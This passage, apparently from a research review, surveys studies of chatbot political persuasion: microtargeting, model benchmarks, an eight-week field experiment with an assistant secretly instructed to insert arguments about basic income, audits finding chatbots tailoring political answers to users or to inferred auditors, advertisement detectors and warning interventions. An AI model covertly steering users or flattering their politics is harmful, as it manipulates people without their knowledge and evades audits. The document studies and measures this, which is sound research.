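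Some studies have found that having a profile of the person makes persuasion much more effective. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Francesco Salvi, who also led the e-book experiment, and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. According to the survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, but significantly more persuasive when it had a few personal details. With those details, it was more persuasive than the human in 64% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements tailored to people's personalities worked better than untailored ones.

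In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about tailoring, but in their experiments conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. Salvi's team measured GPT-4 against human debaters, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots that had personal information with chatbots that did not. An advertisement cannot ask questions or answer objections, so a profile may help it more than it helps a chatbot. The British experiments were also large enough to detect a gain of less than half a point, which would be too small to detect in a study of 900 people. If the smaller study is right, tailoring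 must help much more in a structured debate than in an ordinary chat. The British estimate is the better guide to ordinary political conversations, but it covers only tailoring based on a few facts collected in a survey. An assistant with access to years of private conversations would have far more information about its user, and none of these experiments tested one.

### Newer models against real campaign advertisements

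*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested more recent models on 19,145 people. The first experiment, in August 2025, compared chatbots directly with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The video raised the share of people who supported lower, in-state college tuition fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. When the chatbots argued against a $15 minimum wage, opposition rose by 13.6 points. The researchers estimated from an earlier study that a video would have raised it by 5.9.

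These percentages can't be compared with points on Lin and colleagues' scale. Chen and colleagues counted everyone who expressed any support as a supporter, so a small move from neutral to mild agreement counts as a complete conversion. The chatbots also had much more time, and typically wrote 614 words in a conversation, far more than a speaker can fit into a one-minute video. The experiment shows that a conversation persuades more than one advertisement does, but not that it persuades more per minute.

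In November 2025, the researchers tested four models on the same two issues, with each model arguing against the participant's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. These averages are imprecise, but on the minimum wage alone the difference between Claude and Grok was clear. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the Democratic position. Because participants' own opinions determined which side they heard, this difference might reflect the models, the two issues or the kind of people who take online surveys.

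Chen and colleagues attribute the rise in persuasiveness to the models' greater general ability. Their ranking casts doubt on this, since Grok 4 was the least persuasive even though it did well on tests of reasoning and knowledge when it came out. The ranking fits better with the finding that post-training matters more than size. These experiments include no model released in 2026, so they can't show whether the past year's advances in reasoning have made chatbots more persuasive.

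Facts help some models, but telling a model to use more of them doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues told models to concentrate on information, the instruction that had worked best in Britain. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, and it had also reduced the effect of the older GPT-4.1. Within the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no significant association with how far people's opinions moved. The best predictor was urging people to do something, such as signing a petition or calling their representative. But a model may do this mainly when the user already seems to agree, in which case the call to action would be a result of persuasion and not its cause.

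### Survey answers and real votes

Participants who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may guess what the researchers hope to find and change their answers to be helpful. Several results suggest that this explains only part of the effect. People who talked to a chatbot that used no facts had the same reason to be helpful, but they moved much less. About a third of the effect remained weeks later, when there was no longer a chatbot to agree with. To explain the whole effect, the desire to please would also have to be several times stronger in Canada than in the United States. This desire could still inflate the results if people feel more obliged to give way when an argument is good.

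The participants were also unusual voters, because they had signed up for surveys and were paid for their attention. A referee for Lin and colleagues' paper pointed out that people willing to talk to a chatbot for several minutes may be more open to new arguments than those who would refuse. Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side, but Lin and colleagues' participants each talked to only one chatbot, so the experiments cannot show how much of the change in opinion would remain after an equally good chatbot argued the other side.

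Nobody has a reliable way to convert a survey effect into a campaign effect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla, Le et al., 2025) asked 12 academics and campaign professionals for their best guesses. If a video changed opinions by 16 percentage points in a survey, how much of that effect would remain one day after people saw it as an unskippable YouTube advertisement? If half remained, the effect would be 8 points, and if a hundredth remained, it would be 0.16. A large effect in a survey could therefore be trivial in an election.

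Lin and colleagues recorded stated voting intentions but did not check whether anyone voted, or for whom. In a 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues did measure actions, including whether people signed real petitions after talking to a chatbot. Conversations raised the share who signed by almost 20 percentage points. But the researchers found no correlation between a conversation's effect on opinions and its effect on actions, and supplying more information, which had worked best for changing opinions, gave no advantage in changing actions. Studies of opinions may therefore overestimate or underestimate effects on behaviour. The petition result may also not carry over to voting, because signing online takes a few seconds, while a vote is a choice between rivals that people may have considered for months.

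### Biased assistants with no instruction to persuade

An assistant can influence political opinions without openly arguing for anything. In a 2025 study, Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a chatbot for two tasks: forming opinions on little-known political topics, and dividing a city's budget between services such as policing and education. The researchers gave some of the chatbots a left-wing or right-wing outlook but did not tell them to persuade anyone. Participants' opinions and budgets moved towards the chatbot's side, even when they started on the opposite side. This resembles the quiet steering described earlier more than a debate with a declared opponent, because the participants had asked for help and had no particular reason to expect an argument.

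Writing assistants can have a similar effect. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side. They were more likely to argue for that side in the post and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later found similar shifts on political questions such as the death penalty and fracking. This may be because people who accept a suggestion come to see the resulting sentence as their own opinion.

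A single biased answer can change people's preferences when they know almost nothing else about the candidates. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 paper, describes an experiment in which 1,138 American voters asked an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa about two Australian candidates. One biased answer increased the number who preferred the candidate it favoured by more than 40%. This is a relative increase, so if half the participants had preferred that candidate at first, a 40% increase would raise the share by 20 percentage points, to 70%. The researchers chose foreign candidates so that participants would start out undecided. An American asking about Trump would have much more prior knowledge to weigh against the answer.

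All these assistants gave biased help on a subject, and the researchers then measured opinions on that same subject, usually within a single session. Most everyday requests have nothing to do with politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that tested hidden persuasion under these less favourable conditions.

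## Does hidden political persuasion work in everyday use?

Hidden political persuasion seems to work only weakly when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The best evidence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published on 25 November 2026 by Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski of Columbia University and Joshua Kalla of Yale. In this randomised field experiment, people used an assistant roughly as they ordinarily would for eight weeks while it slipped political arguments into its answers, and their opinions barely changed. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case changed opinions about ten times as much.

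### An assistant with a private goal

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search and voice features like those of ChatGPT or Claude, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota inviting them to use it. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to do small tasks with it, such as planning a trip, to get them used to it. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

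They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the system prompt now contained a secret instruction about universal basic income, which is regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The assistant argued against the policy with people who supported it and for it with people who opposed it. The other 1,738 people had the same assistant without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of those 1,738 people had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view of basic income. Everyone else chatted about autumn instead.

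Under the instruction, the assistant was to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and then add a sentence or two about basic income as "a natural continuation, not a lecture", at most once per conversation. Someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might read, in passing, that regular payments would help people in that position, or that they would cost too much.

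Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the hidden arguments a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and many everyday subjects can lead to it. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy as a response to unemployment caused by AI, and a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman has studied basic income's effects.

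### One percentage point against twenty-one

The table gives the average movement towards the side the chatbot argued. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and lets researchers compare results from different scales.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
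|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Hypothetical vote, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

For the hypothetical vote, the researchers counted support for paying every adult $1,500 a month as a yes and any other answer as a no. The 1-point result is not distinguishable from zero. The result of 0.034 standard deviations is barely statistically significant, and only on a preregistered test that looks for movement in the expected direction. The hidden arguments had no detectable effect in seven weekly surveys during the experiment.

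The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, while people in the hidden group might have last read about basic income weeks before the final survey. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey a month later but dropped it when the hidden effect proved so small, so we don't know how long the open conversation's effect lasted. If about 40% of it remained after a month, as in the British experiments, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 standard deviations, still about four times the hidden effect.

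### Reach, and the effect on those reached

People in the hidden group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them, roughly two per person, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen one, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested questions about money to everyone's home screen. This raised the share to 60%.

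Some of those mentions did not argue the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The overall effect is this share multiplied by the average effect on the people reached, so

effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never received such an argument. The confidence interval runs from zero to 0.136.

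Rarity alone does not explain why the hidden arguments failed, because the people who did receive one moved about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. Even if the assistant had reached everyone, the overall effect would have been only about 0.07.

A likely reason is that the arguments were short and unrelated to what the user was asking about. The sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and a user who wanted help with a budget had no reason to discuss them. The assistant also argued weakly against the policy, often acknowledging its benefits before expressing doubt. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received 1.87 arguments on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but their views did not shift any more than the others' did. Because the difference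 was only about one brief argument, this result tells us little about what would happen if an assistant returned to the subject fifty times.

The influence may also have faded quickly. About a quarter of participants had a conversation that offered an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey, and among them the overall effect was 0.099. Among people with an opening in the last week, it was 0.059. These people were not randomly selected, however, and those who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from the rest.

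An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hidden persuasion can work when the conversation is about the promoted subject. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It secretly argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and gave the others a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. The difference shrank to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine. Unlike in the campaign, the assistant could argue throughout the conversation instead of for a sentence or two, and the subject was different.

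Models are also more persuasive when explicitly told to argue a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models given this instruction with models that discussed the topic in their usual way. The instruction made people 10.6 percentage points more likely to agree with the model's side.

### What users noticed

A provider could tell its assistant to argue more often and more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Study participants noticed even the restrained version a little. On five-point scales, those with the steered assistant rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than the control group rated theirs. They were also less willing to recommend it (by 0.13 points) and to keep using it (by 0.14).

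The participants did not trust the assistant less, though, or send it significantly fewer messages. The researchers paid them $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, so the experiment can't show whether real customers would have left. Someone with years of saved conversations in one assistant might also put up with more than these participants would.

To examine the trade-off another way, Velez and colleagues took 437 messages to which the assistant had replied with a mention of basic income, and generated a second reply to each using the instruction for open persuasion. A separate model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the reply with hidden persuasion higher in 67% of cases. This rose to 80% when the openly persuasive reply also mentioned basic income.

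Users who suspect a bias are less satisfied and harder to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an American survey experiment in which people saw messages about possible political bias before a short conversation with ChatGPT. The strongest message reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%.

### What one point could do in a close election

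Small effects can still matter if enough people use the same assistant. In a hypothetical election with two candidates and 10 million voters, 4 million voters use one assistant. If its provider gets 1% of them to switch from one candidate to the other, the first candidate loses 40,000 votes and the second gains 40,000, so the margin changes by 80,000. That is enough to reverse a result of 50.3% to 49.7%, which is a margin of 60,000 votes.

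The experiment's 1-point estimate already accounts for users the assistant never reached, so it doesn't need to be reduced for them. But the estimate is very uncertain, and its confidence interval, applied to this election, runs from 64,000 votes changed in the wrong direction to 148,000 in the intended one.

The experiment's assistant also argued against whatever each person already thought, whereas a provider that wanted to elect someone would argue in one direction. Perhaps half the users would already support its candidate, so their votes would not change. If the 1-point shift happened only among the other half, 20,000 votes would change and the margin would move by 40,000, which would not change the winner. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a prominent election, where people have firmer opinions, although they accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close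 race.

### How often politics comes up

For most of the year, a provider would find few openings to discuss an election. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in the broadest sense, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. On the experimental platform, 0.74% of conversations were about the midterms, 1.8% about economic problems, 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. A campaign of hidden arguments about abortion would therefore have had far fewer openings than the one about basic income.

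Political conversations with Claude become more common as voting approaches. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, used Anthropic's data for April and May 2026. Under its narrower definition of politics, about half a percent of US conversations were political. In states that held primaries in May, that share grew by about 20% relative to other states. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

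On Election Day in November 2026, about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The election share was about ten times its September level. In the weeks before the 2024 presidential election, election-related activity made up just over 1% of use, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*.

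Political conversations can be a small share of all conversations and still reach a larger share of voters. Someone who has 200 conversations with a chatbot in the autumn and asks about a ballot measure in one of them adds very little to Anthropic's percentage, even though the chatbot has reached that voter. Pew's October figure, 8% of adults, is therefore a better guide to how many people ask chatbots about an election. Claude's users may also differ from those of ChatGPT or Gemini, which are much more widely used.

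### Attention and its price

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) came out before the results of the field experiment. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The experiment supports this. The assistant had its users' attention for about 65 conversations each, but it seldom had a chance to raise the subject, and raising it had little effect.

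An outside campaign has the additional problem of getting people to talk to its chatbot at all. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates what this would cost. Showing a conventional video advertisement costs about 5 cents per view at recent campaign prices. If one view in 2,000 wins a vote, each vote costs $100. For a chatbot, the campaign must first buy advertisements that invite people to a conversation, which brings the cost to about $3.68 per conversation. Only about 5 cents of this is for computing. If one conversation in 20 wins a vote, each vote costs

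$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74.

Under more favourable assumptions, the cost per vote falls to $48. By these estimates, chatbots would save campaigns some money if conversations had as much effect in a campaign as in a survey. But if a conversation moved people by 1 percentage point instead of 5, each vote would cost $368, far more than with ordinary advertising.

The calculation doesn't apply to the provider of a popular assistant, because it already has an audience. Its main risk is losing users who notice the persuasion.

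Other writers have looked for signs of AI persuasion outside experiments. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the elections of 2024 and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute in which chatbots moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but finds no evidence of similar success outside experiments. These findings are a reason to doubt that anyone has used chatbots to swing an election by a wide margin. They are weaker evidence against small effects, since a shift of half a point would be very hard to separate from everything else that influences a vote. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that current systems probably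 do not out-persuade professionals in the real world, but warns that it is surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive they are.

### What a more determined provider could do

The experiment tested one restrained instruction in a system prompt. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also use post-training to make its model more persuasive. If post-training doubled the effect on each person reached, the overall effect would still be only about 0.07 standard deviations. But training could also teach a model to bring up the issue more often when a conversation offers an opening. The assistant in the experiment mentioned basic income in only 11% of such conversations.

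A provider could make its assistant rely on biased sources, or outsiders could supply them by publishing material written for chatbots. Users may give more weight to a claim with a link to a news site than to the assistant's own opinion. Sources may have contributed to the effect in the social media test, because the secret instruction also told the assistant to search for evidence of benefits and feature it in its answers. The test can't separate the effect of the sources from that of the arguments.

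A provider could also tilt all its political answers to the left or right instead of promoting a single policy. In Anthropic's September figures, conversations that touch on politics broadly are about eleven times as common as those about elections, so the tilt would reach many more people. Small changes of opinion on many issues might add up to a different view of a party, which an experiment on one policy would not detect. The researchers reply that such a tilt would change answers on many topics, giving outside testers more chances to find it.

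Eight weeks is also short compared with the years for which people may use an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied repeated use by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had information from a questionnaire, and some had no information about the user. Repeated exposure changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. This suggests that people can become attached to an assistant that has little information about them, but the study did not test whether attachment makes them easier to persuade about politics. In the field experiment, the hidden arguments had a somewhat larger effect on people who already trusted the assistant (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could be due to chance. The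 effects of repeated persuasion would also have to build up faster than they fade, since the effect of the social media conversations disappeared within nine weeks.

The experiment is least informative about people who ask a chatbot how to vote. Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring up politics are probably the most politically engaged, and therefore the hardest to influence. This is plausible for a presidential race, but Anthropic found that Claude's users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where even an engaged voter may know almost nothing about the options. These users are asking about the very candidate or measure that a chatbot might promote, and someone who asks on Election Day may vote before the effect fades. The large effects of open arguments about the Massachusetts ballot measure are probably a better guide to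 such cases than the 0.034 effect of the hidden campaign.

In the invented election, suppose 2% of the assistant's 4 million users ask it how to vote on an obscure ballot measure, and a steered answer switches the votes of 20% of them. That would switch 4,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 16,000 votes and change the margin by 32,000. The provider would have to alter the assistant's answers to only 80,000 people, all of whom had asked for its advice.

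## Why is steering hard to notice, and do warnings or audits help?

To notice steering, a user would have to know what the chatbot would otherwise have answered. Outsiders can estimate this by asking controlled questions many times, and such audits have found chatbots giving different political answers to different people. Audits are much better at finding broad, lasting changes than narrow ones. Warnings can make people harder to persuade, but also more resistant to accurate information.

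### What a user cannot see

Opponents, journalists and regulators can all watch the same party television ad and object to it, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that someone who gets a balanced answer cannot know that another user got a partisan one, because the difference is visible only when their conversations are compared.

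Two people who type the same words into a search engine usually get similar lists. A chatbot may tell one traveller about the Alba first and another about the Miramar, either by chance or because it has stored that the second traveller enjoys nightlife. Neither of these innocent reasons could explain a slant in a broadcast spot that everyone sees.

When an assistant steers users by leaving out an option, they have nothing to check. If it never mentions a hotel such as the Alba, every sentence in its answer may still be true. By contrast, a viewer can replay a television advertisement and test each claim, and a hotel that a search engine has demoted usually still appears in the list. Qiu and Mei consider omission hard to detect or contest because users cannot discount an influence they do not perceive.

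People learn to be wary of commercial breaks and sponsored search results because they look different from what surrounds them, but a chatbot can promote a hotel in the same tone it uses to give directions to the station. In the e-book experiment, only about a fifth of the people who were exposed to active, unlabelled persuasion reported any bias.

Unlike a television ad, an assistant also earns trust through its other work. Someone whose assistant has just repaired a spreadsheet and explained a doctor's letter has good reason to think it competent, but that competence isn't evidence that its hotel advice is honest.

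### Recovering the missing comparison

Auditors of chatbots borrow a method from discrimination research, in which researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Auditors send a chatbot questions that differ in one detail, such as the user's politics or the candidate's party. Since answers vary by chance, they have to repeat each question many times. Providers also keep changing their models, so auditors have to ask the same questions for months and save the answers.

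Suppose that an untouched assistant recommends the Miramar in 50% of its answers, and an auditor suspects that the hotel's owner has raised this to 55%. By the usual thresholds, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of answers needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the thresholds. For 55% against 50%,

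n = 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

To distinguish a rate of 52% from one of 50%, the auditor needs about 9,800 answers in each group. A program can collect that many through a developers' interface, but it would be hard to get them from real people's accounts. This calculation covers only one question. Combining answers to many questions helps if the slant is general, but not if it concerns a single hotel.

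Outsiders rarely see the answer a chatbot would have given without steering, so they compare answers across accounts, model versions or rival chatbots. Even a clear difference does not show who caused it. Qiu and Mei note that a paying advertiser, a platform favouring its own products and a third party tampering with web pages can all have similar effects on the answers.

### Answers that depend on the user's politics

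Timoneda's audit covered 7,500 conversations with six systems in 2026. Scripted users revealed their opinions on a topic over seven messages of small talk, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The scripts differed only in the topic and the user's views. Each combination of system, topic and political identity had 50 conversations. By the formula above, that is enough to detect a difference between 50% and 76%, but not a five-point difference.

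Two language models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The averages in the table include only answers that took a position.

| System | Answers that took no position | Lowest and highest averages across user groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
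| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate answers |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT told liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. The averages for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are less certain because these systems rarely took a position.

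A single score for political bias would hide most of this. If refusals count as 5, a chatbot that refuses everyone gets the same average as one that answers 10 to liberals and 0 to conservatives. Refusals can also mislead. DeepSeek usually declined the direct question, but its replies to the user's earlier remarks had already leaned towards the user's views. Its replies to the user's fourth and last statement of opinion averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

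All six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. On climate change, four gave every user the scientific consensus, while Grok sided with sceptics in roughly a quarter of its answers to them. All six adapted to the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes from this that their restraint on politics is a choice by developers, not a technical limit.

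Timoneda had also saved conversations with Grok 3 from February. Grok 3 gave liberal answers to liberals and conservative answers to conservatives, whereas Grok 4.3 matched its answers to the user's politics only for conservatives. With refusals counted as 5, the overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a test that tracked the average would probably have missed the change. Nobody can repeat the comparison with new questions, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

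A chatbot can learn to agree with users from training that rewards approval, without anyone wanting to win a vote, so agreement is not necessarily steering. But these results show that an auditor who tests a chatbot only with an account that has no history will miss much of what it tells other people.

The differences were much smaller in a test with real accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off, in the last days before the November midterms. The researchers used the two answers without memory to measure how much the wording varied by chance, then looked for differences beyond that. Memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

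ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone were similar. These results are preliminary and cover one product over four days, but they are a better guide to the size of the effect in ordinary use than Timoneda's, because Timoneda's users had just declared their views over seven messages.

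### When the chatbot adapts to the auditor

An auditor who gives no personal details may still affect a model's answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only how the asker described themselves. On 500 questions that divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

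The researchers also asked the models to describe the person behind an unmarked question. In 94% of replies, the models named someone like a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75% of the time they predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the models lean left under ordinary test conditions, but argue that this partly reflects the models' inferences about who is testing them. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the large shift after one added phrase is hard to dismiss.

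Providers also object that many audits test the wrong product. Convovo found that, when pressed, GPT nearly always chose Democrats and Grok nearly always chose Republicans. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the developers' interface does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This objection is fair, and it also applies to Timoneda's audit. But OpenAI controls both versions, and outsiders cannot easily test the consumer app thousands of times.

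Aims that a developer has trained into a model may also not show under ordinary questioning.

### What counts as neutral?

Auditors who agree on what a chatbot answered may still disagree about whether the answer was biased. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers used six models to write just over 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, then compared the texts with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that five models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. But the middle of Swedish politics differs from the middle of American politics, and it shifts when the parties change their positions.

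Another method is to compare how a chatbot treats matching topics. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs a topic associated with the left and one associated with the right, and has a judge model score any difference in treatment from 0 to 2. This avoids defining the political centre, but someone has to decide which topics match.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) use approval from people on both sides to decide which answer to a political question is neutral. They first exclude any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one is the one the two sides approve of most equally. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

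| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok looks the most neutral of the three chatbots if only equal treatment matters, but conservatives approved of Claude's answers more than Grok's. Liberals approved of Claude's answers even more than conservatives did. The two-paragraph answers did well with both sides and were the neutral choice on 60% of the issues. People's approval of them was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers taking only their own side, so a provider might not lose many users by being balanced.

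Some participants rejected the idea of balance. One wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Stray and colleagues tested questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, but not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Timoneda similarly treated the middle of the scale as neutral on abortion but the scientific consensus as the right answer on climate change. *NewsBench* (2026) applies different standards to factual, loaded and open-ended questions, on the view that no single scale of neutrality fits them all.

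This dispute matters less for detecting steering than for judging a chatbot's politics, because an auditor looking for steering needs to compare the chatbot's answers with those it would have given without steering, rather than with neutral ones. If a provider secretly moved its chatbot from the left to the exact centre to please a government, an audit of neutrality would show an improvement, but auditors who had asked the same questions over time would see that the answers had changed.

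### Software that looks for advertising

Software can find hidden advertisements that name a product, at least in tests. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on answers from services such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, after language models had inserted advertisements into the answers. They then tested the detectors on the same advertisements rewritten by newer models and in new styles, some deliberately subtle.

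The best detector, which classifies individual words, found about 99% or more of the advertisements in every test. A much simpler one, which could run on a phone with little computing power, found 91% of the familiar kind but only 43% of the subtle ones written by newer models. Another lightweight detector found about half of the subtle ones, and most of its alarms were false. These weaknesses matter because an ad blocker would ideally run on the user's own device.

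Even the best detector could raise many false alarms if hidden advertising is rare. In the tests, it wrongly flagged roughly 0.2% of the answers without advertisements. If 100 of every 100,000 real answers contained a hidden advertisement, the detector would find about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 200 other answers.

These detectors also look only for inserted promotion, so they would find no advertisement in an answer that describes the Miramar's location at length and leaves out the noise. Qiu and Mei argue that detecting this kind of framing requires comparing the answer with the untouched version, which a program reading a single answer does not have.

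### Do warnings protect people?

A short warning about a chatbot's possible motives can make it much less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The researchers instructed the chatbot to change participants' minds, but warned some participants beforehand that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue.

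The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). They did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this gave no detectable extra protection. The effects in that experiment were only borderline statistically significant, so the combined figure is more reliable than either result from Grok alone.

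*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* shows that warning people about an AI's bias can make them more resistant to information that most economists consider correct. In the study, ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, under instructions to stay truthful. The strongest warning of bias against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28% and lowered the share of people who completely abandoned their misconception from 34% to 22%. People who saw this warning wrote and argued more, and they trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards.

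A general notice that AI systems can be biased had no effect in this experiment, although Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked. The wording may explain the difference. The notice described bias as an imperfection that AI companies try to correct, while their warning described a possible attempt to manipulate the reader. The experiments also used different topics and measures, so this explanation needs a direct test.

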